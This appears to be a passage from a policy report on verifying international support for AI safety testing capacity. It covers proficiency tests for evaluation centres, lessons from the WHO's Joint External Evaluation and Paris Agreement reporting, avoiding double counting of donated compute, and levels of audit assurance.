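An AI version could use transcripts, the written records of a model's answers and actions. Suppose the organiser sends 200 transcripts to each testing centre, and a panel of experts has already agreed that 40 of them show unsafe behaviour. The permitted standard deviation is 4. A centre that reports 52 unsafe transcripts has a z-score of (52 − 40) ÷ 4 = 3 and needs to find out why. The organiser should also compare the answers one by one, because a centre that missed ten unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged ten safe ones would still report 40 and get a perfect z-score of 0.

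Laboratories usually know when a sample is a test, and may give it to their best people. Some organisers disguise samples as ordinary work to prevent this. A regulator could do the same with an AI testing centre by including a model with known faults among the centre's normal requests, if its management had agreed to such checks in advance.

### The WHO's Joint External Evaluation

Health officials have the most experience scoring a whole country's abilities from outside. The WHO launched the Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to assess how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. Participation is voluntary. The country scores itself. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week to question officials and inspect sites. The two sides agree on final scores and priorities, and the WHO publishes the report.

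The current edition, from 2022, has 56 indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratories, surveillance and the health workforce. Each indicator has five levels: no capacity, limited, developed, demonstrated and sustainable. The best indicators define the levels by what people can do. In the first edition, for example, a country reached level 4 for laboratory testing if its laboratories could carry out at least five of ten core tests. For level 5 it also needed a national system for buying supplies and checking quality.

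COVID-19 then provided a hard test of the scores. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness are not correlated with countries' COVID-19 detection response time and mortality outcome* (2020), Haider and colleagues compared both sets of scores with the time each country took to detect its first case and with deaths per million people by July 2020. They reported no correlation with either. The risk of importing cases from China predicted detection times much better than the scores did, and the share of people aged 65 and over predicted deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators examined 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and infection or fatality rates, but infection rates were lower where people trusted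 their government and each other.

Despite these results, the evaluations may still have measured something, because countries with good laboratories find and report more of their deaths, which makes them look worse. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this by using estimates of excess deaths and adjusting for age, and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower mortality. Researchers compile that index separately from the Joint External Evaluation, mostly from public documents, but Haider and colleagues found that the two sets of scores agreed closely.

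The evaluation seems to have measured some real abilities, but those abilities were only one influence on what happened in the pandemic, since a government can have excellent laboratories and ignore their results. The scores may also be too generous, because the experts have to agree on them with the officials they are assessing.

An AI version of the method can keep the self-assessment, the visit and the published levels, but it should replace as much of the negotiation as possible with practical tasks that have known answers. The organiser should also check later whether the scores predicted outcomes such as which centres found faults that became public after a model's release.

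### An examination for an AI evaluation team

The following design tests a national centre's team three times: before the help begins, when it ends and twelve months later. The team has two weeks to evaluate a model it has not seen before and write a report for a regulator. An examiner with no connection to the helper has added 60 faults to the model and the test software. Some are unsafe answers that appear only in certain situations, and others are software errors that hide such answers.

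One task should require the team to adapt a test to its own country, because a team that can only follow the helper's manual would struggle to do so. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* describes a widely used test of bias in question answering that covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender and religion, but not caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators had to check and rewrite the questions, ask annotators whether they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages and develop new measures.

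The examiner gives the team one of five levels.

| Level | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | It cannot complete an evaluation |
| 2 | It completes one with the helper's assistance |
| 3 | It completes one alone on a familiar model, following written instructions |
| 4 | It completes one alone on an unfamiliar model, adapts a test and finds most of the faults |
| 5 | It does all this after a change of staff, and can pay for the work from its own budget |

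During the examination, the helper must not answer questions or log in to the team's machines. The team may use any AI assistant it normally has. If the helper pays for that assistant, the team should work without it for part of the time, because the helper could withdraw it. Many of the 20 practitioners Dias interviewed in developing countries saw the lack of compute as a major challenge, and she reports that access to a closed model can cost thousands of dollars. A skilled team could therefore fail because of its budget, so the examiner should supply compute and model access to everyone and separately record whether the centre can normally afford them.

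Suppose the team finds 12 faults before the help, 45 when it ends and 35 a year later. The share of the gain that lasted is:

(35 − 12) ÷ (45 − 12) = 70 per cent

With 60 faults, a fall from 45 to 35 is about the smallest that would be hard to explain by chance. If the examiner had planted only 12, the equivalent fall would be from nine to seven, which could easily be chance.

Whoever is on the team at the time takes the last examination. If two of the five people the helper trained have left but the score has not fallen, the others have passed on what they learned. If the score has fallen, the examiner can give the three who stayed a short individual test to find out whether they have forgotten things or the skill left with their colleagues. The record should also show where the two went, because the country keeps their skill if they moved to another ministry rather than abroad.

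A twelve-month test needs a budget and a date in the original agreement, because the helper's project will probably have closed by then. It also needs a promise that a poor result will not automatically end support. Without that promise, a centre has good reason to hire a consultant for the two weeks of the test to help its staff pass.

### The claim about German-trained officials

In its July 2025 report proposing a Global Fund for AI, the UN writes that over 87 per cent of graduates of a GIZ course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It presents this figure as proof that non-monetary help works, but cites no source for it.

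The course is probably the five-module programme that South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council ran for GIZ in late 2021. *Handbook for Implementing a Capacity Building Programme for Policy Makers on AI* (Adams, Aneja and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. Officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana met online for two sessions per module and did group assignments in between. A final survey, the week after the closing ceremony, asked how satisfied they were and whether they felt the modules had equipped them to develop AI policy, but it did not measure what they could do.

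The handbook cannot be the source of the 87 per cent figure, because GIZ published it in May 2022, only about five months after the course ended. The strategies that FAIR Forward later reported do not fit the figure well either, because they came from Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, half of the six places that sent officials. Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023, within 18 months of the course, but Kenya did not launch its strategy until March 2025. The figure may come from a later course or an unpublished survey. Until the UN or GIZ provides the data, a verifier should record the claim as unsupported.

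Even with the data, nobody could check the sentence without further definitions.

| Words in the claim | What needs defining |
|---|---|
| "87 per cent" | Whether this is a share of people, countries or survey answers, and out of how many; seven out of eight would be 87.5 per cent |
| "graduates" | Which courses and years, and whether people who did not answer count |
| "implemented" | Whether the government drafted a strategy, adopted it, paid for it or carried it out |
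| "national AI strategies" | Whether a policy for one state or one sector qualifies |
| "within 18 months" | When the period starts, and whether work on the strategy had already begun |

One official cannot implement a national strategy alone. The 2021 course had country groups of about five people, so if one government adopted a strategy, all five of its graduates could be counted as successes. The officials from Telangana work for a state government, and India had already published a national strategy in 2018, before the course.

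The claim also needs a comparison, because many governments were adopting AI strategies anyway. BMZ Digital's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics* puts the number at over 60. The ministries that sent officials were probably more interested in AI policy than most, and some had already started writing one. In the first module, the organisers asked participants what was unique about AI in their country, and one answered, "we are finalising with AI policy". A course can improve a policy at that stage, but it can't have caused the government's decision to write one.

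The UN could compare countries that had no strategy when their officials took the course with similar countries that sent nobody. If 87 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second adopted a strategy within 18 months, the course would explain at most 27 percentage points, and less if the first group was already keener to adopt one.

### Showing that the help made the difference

Large programmes can choose recipients by lottery and compare them with those who were not chosen. Providers of AI safety support usually have few recipients and seldom want to refuse any, but they can still learn something from the order in which recipients get help.

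Suppose five centres want the same training and the provider can send its team to only one at a time. The provider sets the order by lottery, and an examiner tests all five centres every three months. If each centre improves only after its own training begins, luck is a poor explanation, because only one of the 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) matches the pattern. With three centres there are only six possible orders, so the match would happen by chance one time in six. Every centre eventually gets the training, but a country with an urgent need may object to waiting for a lottery, in which case the provider can serve it first and draw lots for the rest. The comparison weakens if the first centres pass the course material on to those still waiting.

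A matched comparison measures the recipient against a similar centre that receives no help. If the recipient's score rises from 40 to 70 while the other centre's rises from 45 to 60, the estimated effect is (70 − 40) − (60 − 45) = 15 points, half the recipient's 30-point gain. The verifier must choose the comparison centre before seeing the results, since it is easy to find one afterwards that makes the help look good. With only two centres, one resignation at either could produce the whole difference.

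Applicants rejected from a course are a natural comparison group for its graduates. The first three GIZ boot camps received 7,600 applications for 120 places. Among the graduates who answered the survey, the share out of work fell from 50 to 23 per cent, but Olaya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish that the boot camps caused this. Many of the rejected applicants will also have found jobs in that time. A short survey of those who narrowly missed a place would show how many.

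When there is only one recipient, a verifier can trace contributions instead. The verifier writes down each step by which the help should have worked, then looks for evidence that it happened and for evidence of other explanations. For a national strategy, the steps might be that an official learned a method on a course, used it in a draft, and persuaded the ministry to keep it. Dated drafts could show whether the method appeared only after the course. The verifier should also ask what help others were giving at the time and talk to officials who never met the provider.

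Some evidence is much stronger than the rest. A minister's letter of thanks proves little, because ministers send such letters whether or not the help made a difference. Suppose a template from the course appears in the final strategy, and the verifier judges this eight times as likely if the course influenced the text as if it did not. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the odds at eight to one that the course had an influence. These judgements are rough, but writing them down lets others dispute them. Tracing can show that a provider contributed to a result but usually not how much, so the verifier should write "contributed to the data protection chapter" and not "produced 30 per cent of the strategy".

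### What earlier technical co-operation left behind

Past evaluations suggest that transfers of expertise leave less lasting ability than course reports indicate. Elliot Berg's *Rethinking Technical Cooperation* (1993), a study of Africa for the UN Development Programme, found that foreign experts were often good at getting a job done but much worse at leaving local institutions able to do it. *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found a similar problem with courses. Most participants had learned something, but the training improved what their organisations could do only about half the time, and people often returned to workplaces without the resources or incentives to use what they had learned.

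Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran a rare experiment on advice to organisations, using 17 textile firms in India. Some firms received five months of free help from consultants, while the others received one month in which the consultants only diagnosed problems. To make up for the small number of firms, the researchers collected weekly data from the factories. Productivity in the factories that received the full help rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

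*Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), by several of the same researchers, covers a return visit about nine years after the experiment. The factories that had received the full help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still better managed than the comparison group. Firms gave the departure of managers as one of the main reasons. Methods for testing AI models change faster than methods for weaving cloth, so an evaluation team could lose its advantage sooner, and its twelve-month examination should be the first of several.

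## Adding up reports and deciding who checks them

Several organisations may handle the same support on its way to a testing centre, and each may report it. Even if every report is accurate, their sum can be several times the amount given. A verifier who wants a total for a country or a fund therefore has to know which reports describe the same transfer, and who has checked them.

### How $10 million becomes $30 million

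Suppose a cloud company supplies an international fund with $10 million in compute credits (all figures are invented). A government has paid the company for $4 million of them. The fund passes all the credits on to national testing centres, which use $6 million worth before the rest expire.

The company reports $10 million, the government reports $4 million, the fund reports distributing $10 million, and the centres record $6 million as used. A researcher who adds these figures gets $30 million, although the two original providers gave $10 million between them and the centres used $6 million. The company's own gift was only $6 million, because it sold the other credits to the government. (The expired credits were also worth $4 million, but that is a coincidence.)

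Four rules prevent double counting. First, the original provider gives each transfer a single ID number, and everyone who later handles the support uses that number in their reports. Second, every report names the original provider, meaning whoever bore the cost. Third, each stage of a transfer has its own column, and nobody adds across columns. Fourth, someone matches the provider's records with the recipient's.

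| Report by | Transfer number | Original provider | Committed | Delivered | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | C-2028-001 | Company | $6 million | | |
| Government | G-2028-001 | Government | $4 million | | |
| Fund | Both | Company and government | | $10 million | |
| Testing centres | Both | Company and government | | Confirm the fund's figure | $6 million |
| **Total** | | | **$10 million** | **$10 million** | **$6 million** |

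The parties also need a rule for sharing the credit for use. Otherwise the government could say that the centres used its $4 million first, the company could say the same of its $6 million, and together they would claim $10 million of use. The simplest rule is to split the credit by the original shares, which gives the company $3.6 million of the use and the government $2.4 million.

The verifier should match records in accelerator-hours where possible, because the two sides may use different prices. If a number is missing, the verifier can compare the recipient, chip type, quantity and dates, but two gifts of 10,000 H100 hours to one centre in the same month would look like a single gift. A record that appears on only one side may still be accurate, because the other side may not report at all or may report a year later. The verifier should publish such records on a separate line and leave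 them out of the confirmed total.

### Who could do the checking

The table compares five possible checkers. "Peers" are other governments or safety institutes.

| Checker | Independence | Access | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | None | Full access to its own bills and accounts, but little to the recipient's work | Low | It counts everything it sent, at a flattering price |
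| Recipient | Partial, since it may want another grant | Best for use and for staff skills | Low in money, but high in time for a small centre | It confirms whatever the provider has written |
| Peers | Moderate, since they may face review by the same people later | Whatever the parties agree to show | Staff time and travel | They are too polite |
| Accredited auditor | Good, unless it depends on the provider for work | The client's records, and the other side's only by agreement | High | It checks the sums but cannot recognise a safety test |
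| International secretariat | Good, within limits that member states set | Usually only what the parties submit | Moderate, once a system exists | It compiles figures that it has no power to question |

Checking by recipients, a secretariat and auditors together would work better than checking by any one of them. Recipients can confirm delivery, the secretariat can match the records, and auditors can examine a sample in depth. Providers should pay for the auditors through a common pool and let the secretariat assign them, because an auditor whom a provider hires directly has a reason not to upset that provider.

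### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance on reports of this kind. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of missing a material error acceptably low. An error is material if it could change a reader's decision. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, for example that the report is correct in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee.

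For limited assurance, the auditor does less work than for reasonable assurance, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures. It concludes only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a material error. A provider may describe either kind of assurance as "independently assured", so readers should check which one it bought.

In the earlier example, a testing centre logged 129,600 accelerator-hours. For limited assurance, an auditor might compare that total with the size of the cluster and interview the manager. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also sample jobs, inspect their output and confirm the allocation with the cluster's operator. If the auditor treated an error of 5 per cent as material, the threshold would be 6,480 hours, and the 2,100 hours that the centre could not explain would fall below it. But those hours could still be material if someone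 had used them for work that the grant prohibited.

Both levels need agreed criteria. An auditor can check whether a company provided 216,000 H100 hours at a stated price, but not whether it provided "substantial support".

### What countries report under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change is a useful precedent because it combines reports on international support with outside review. Nearly every country belongs to the agreement, which was adopted under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Since 2024, its members have had to submit biennial transparency reports covering their emissions, climate policies and international support.

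Under the UNFCCC rules, developed countries must report the support they provide, and other providers should do so. *Technical Details*, a World Resources Institute guide, adds that developing countries should report the support they need and receive, while the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. As a result, there is often no recipient's record to compare with the provider's.

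Countries report on three kinds of support:

- **Finance.** Providers list support for the previous two years and explain their definitions, exchange rates and whether the amounts are committed or disbursed. They also report private finance that their public spending or policies brought in.
- **Technology transfer.** Providers describe their strategy and list activities, with details such as the recipient, sector, type of technology and status. This list has no field for money.
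- **Capacity-building.** Providers describe their support and how it responds to needs that developing countries have identified.

The rules require providers to explain how they avoided double counting when several countries supported the same activity, and how they divided support for a project among several recipients. But providers may choose their own methods, so two careful countries can still both count the same money.

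### What reviewers may judge

A team of technical experts reviews each report. The UNFCCC's secretariat chooses the team and aims to balance experts from developed and developing countries, according to the text of the rules on Gender Climate Tracker. The team checks whether the report follows the rules, asks the government questions and identifies possible improvements. Governments can then question one another in a separate public stage, and a global stocktake every five years assesses collective progress.

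The experts are not allowed to judge whether a country's support is adequate. For example, they can point out that a government failed to explain its exchange rate, but not that it gave too little. *Transparency Without Results* (Li, 2026), a study for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that the system therefore rewards countries for following procedure rather than for meeting their obligations.

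That criticism is fair if the aim is to hold rich countries to a duty to help. It matters less for verifying AI transfers, because a verifier can establish that 216,000 hours arrived without deciding whether the provider should have given more. For verification, the location of the review is a bigger weakness. Experts review first reports in the country that wrote them, so they can question a donor's ministries but don't travel to the recipient to see whether the equipment works.

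### What the first reports and reviews showed

By 15 April 2025, 109 members had submitted at least one part of their first report, but only 66 had submitted the tables on support, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). The full analysis, UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), puts climate finance provided or mobilised by countries at an average of $63.17 billion a year for 2021 and 2022. Direct and regional support made up 61.4 per cent of this, multilateral funds and banks 16.2 per cent, and finance mobilised by public action 22.4 per cent.

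Much of this money may not have reached anyone. Countries reported 80.3 per cent of their direct and regional support as commitments. For multilateral support, 25 of the 29 providers that gave climate-specific figures reported what they had paid into funds and banks, not what those institutions had paid out. In the compute credits example, this would be like knowing what the fund received but not what it sent to the testing centres.

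Recipients' figures were incomplete too. Forty-nine developing countries reported $60.84 billion in finance received, for projects that began in many different years. They marked only 37.2 per cent of it as received or partly received and 14.8 per cent as committed, and gave no status for the remaining 48 per cent.

The figures for technology show why matching providers' and recipients' reports matters. Providers listed 226 activities for water and sanitation, while recipients listed only three. The two lists came from different sets of countries, covered different activities and often left out the sector, so the gap doesn't show that almost nothing arrived. Without a shared ID number for each activity, nobody can tell how many of the 226 are missing from the recipients' list because the recipient didn't report them, and how many never happened. Providers also listed far more capacity-building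 activities than recipients did, 8,339 compared with 1,814. Countries divide such work into activities differently. UNFCCC (2025) noted that some of the older national reports listed each item of support, while others described only general types.

Countries reported 1,483 technology support activities, of which 33 per cent were complete, 27 per cent were ongoing and 40 per cent had no status. Li overstates the evidence in writing that about 45 per cent of the support was ongoing and so had not yet reached developing countries. That figure is a share of only the 888 activities with a status, and an ongoing project may already have delivered most of its equipment.

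Her criticism of the definitions is more convincing. By December 2025, 32 developed members, including the European Union, had submitted first reports, and 23 of them had attached the technology table. Some used markers from aid statistics to identify technology transfer, while others searched for keywords or picked examples by hand. New Zealand counted both equipment and "soft" technology such as skills, while Canada started from a broad definition but limited its report to work led by the government. Some entries gave the recipient only as "global" or "regional", so they can't be matched with any particular country's records.

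The secretariat also made mistakes. Its summary gives the share of direct and regional finance as 64.1 per cent instead of 61.4, which makes the three shares add up to 102.7 per cent. Elsewhere it puts the gift element of that finance at $34.96 million, but the grants alone came to roughly $31 billion, so the figure should almost certainly be $34.96 billion. Readers can find both errors with simple arithmetic, and a secretariat for AI transfers should publish its data so that outsiders can check its figures in the same way.

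There is less evidence about the reviews. By 5 June 2026, 91 developing countries had submitted their first reports, but many had not yet gone through review, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). Many countries said the review results had helped them understand the rules and find gaps in their capacity. One planned to use its review to improve how it tracked its climate policies. Reviews therefore seem useful for improving reports, but this does not show that they catch false claims about support.

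Most first reports from developed countries covered 2021 and 2022 but came out in late 2024 or 2025. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a paper by an American climate think tank, notes that second reports are due in December 2026 and that governments must review the rules by 2028. It also notes long-standing complaints about the lack of a common method for valuing support. For AI, a delay of two or three years could mean that the credits have expired and the models a centre meant to test have been replaced before anyone reads the report, so providers should report at least once a year.

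### The UN's proposed coordination platform

In its July 2025 report, the UN suggested a platform where funders of AI capacity-building could coordinate. The platform could develop standard metrics, evaluate projects impartially, publish an annual report on the state of AI capacity-building and hold a quarterly forum where large donors share their plans. It would not finance projects itself.

Common metrics would help a verifier most, because they would make funders' figures comparable. The quarterly forum could stop two donors from paying separately for the same training course, but if they paid for one course together, both could still report its full cost. To prevent that, the platform would have to give every transfer a number and match the records. The UN also envisages an annual report with case studies and lessons, but the report would need a table of confirmed transfers to show what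 countries had received.

It may be difficult to keep evaluation impartial. *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, from the think tank Global Solutions Initiative, warns that technology companies could use their funding to gain political influence or privileged access to new markets. It also notes that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. If that office ran the platform with money from a cloud company, it would have to judge that company's gifts. Funders could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a fixed multi-year budget and having no say in which transfers the evaluators examine.

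A related scheme, the UN-supported network of AI capacity-building centres, has already begun, and the UN hoped such a network would help coordinate gifts in kind. The centres could test a common record among themselves before asking larger funders to adopt it. The funders' platform is separate and would need donors to share their plans and accept common metrics.

### Objections to verification

Small recipients may spend more time reporting on support than using it. Many developing countries told the UNFCCC that they depended on a few trained people and on foreign consultants, and a group of countries said that the reporting tools suited larger states better than small islands. If a testing centre had eight donors and each wanted a quarterly report that took two days to write, the centre would spend 64 working days a year on reports. If each donor instead filled in a shared annual record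 and the centre needed half a day to correct each one, the total would be four days. A busy centre could more easily sign a prefilled record without reading it, so the form should ask for at least one fact from the centre's own records, such as the date of the first job.

Commercial and security secrecy is a limited obstacle because publishing only totals keeps most details private. But a total can still reveal too much. If only one institute in a country uses donated H100s, for example, the national total reveals that institute's figure. In such cases, the secretariat can combine figures from several countries or delay publication.

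Recipients also have reasons not to contradict a provider. A centre that reports a missing delivery may lose its next grant, and if only one company offers free compute, the centre cannot replace it. A secretariat can make it easier to report problems by asking every recipient the same questions each year, so that answering them is not an accusation. If the reports don't match, it can publish the mismatch but wait for an investigation before saying who is wrong. Neither step protects the centre completely, because the provider will know who received its credits. Auditors should therefore visit some centres without waiting for a complaint.

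A harder objection to answer is that providers will give whatever is easiest to count. If governments and companies compete to rank highly for the accelerator-hours they provide, one may send another 10,000 hours to a centre that needs an engineer for a month. More measures help only partly, since providers can aim for those as well. Li wants climate reports to cover outcomes as well as activities, but outcomes are harder to measure, and the extra work would fall partly on countries that already struggle to report.

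A reasonable compromise is to publish no overall ranking and report compute, tools and expertise separately. Each year the secretariat could also ask recipients which support they would least like to lose and which they would exchange for something else. Their answers could show that a large gift was of little use, though measuring ability would still require a practical test. Providers should also be free to describe valuable help in words when no unit suits it.

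### How much checking a transfer needs

How thoroughly a transfer is checked should depend on both its size and the damage that a false report or misuse could do. The thresholds below are proposals that a secretariat could adjust after a trial.

| Transfer | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Under $100,000 and low risk, such as a short course or a small cloud grant | A shared record that the recipient confirms, with an audit of one in 20 chosen at random |
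| $100,000 to $5 million and low risk | The shared record, matching by a secretariat, and limited assurance |
| Over $5 million | Reasonable assurance, including a sample of jobs or a test of the recipient's staff |
| High risk at any size, such as shipped advanced chips or restricted test sets | Reasonable assurance of delivery and use, with checks on storage and access from the start |

A $30,000 audit would take up 60 per cent of a $50,000 grant but only 0.3 per cent of a $10 million one. Auditing small grants at random leaves most of them unchecked, but providers that exaggerate still run some risk of being caught. If each small grant has a 5 per cent chance of being audited, a provider that inflates ten of them has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of having at least one selected. For 20 inflated grants, the chance is 64 per cent.

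Providers could try to avoid the stricter checks by splitting a $6 million gift into 60 or more small ones. The secretariat should therefore apply the thresholds to the total one provider gives one recipient in a year. It should also move a transfer to a stricter check if the two sides' records differ by more than an agreed margin and neither can explain why.
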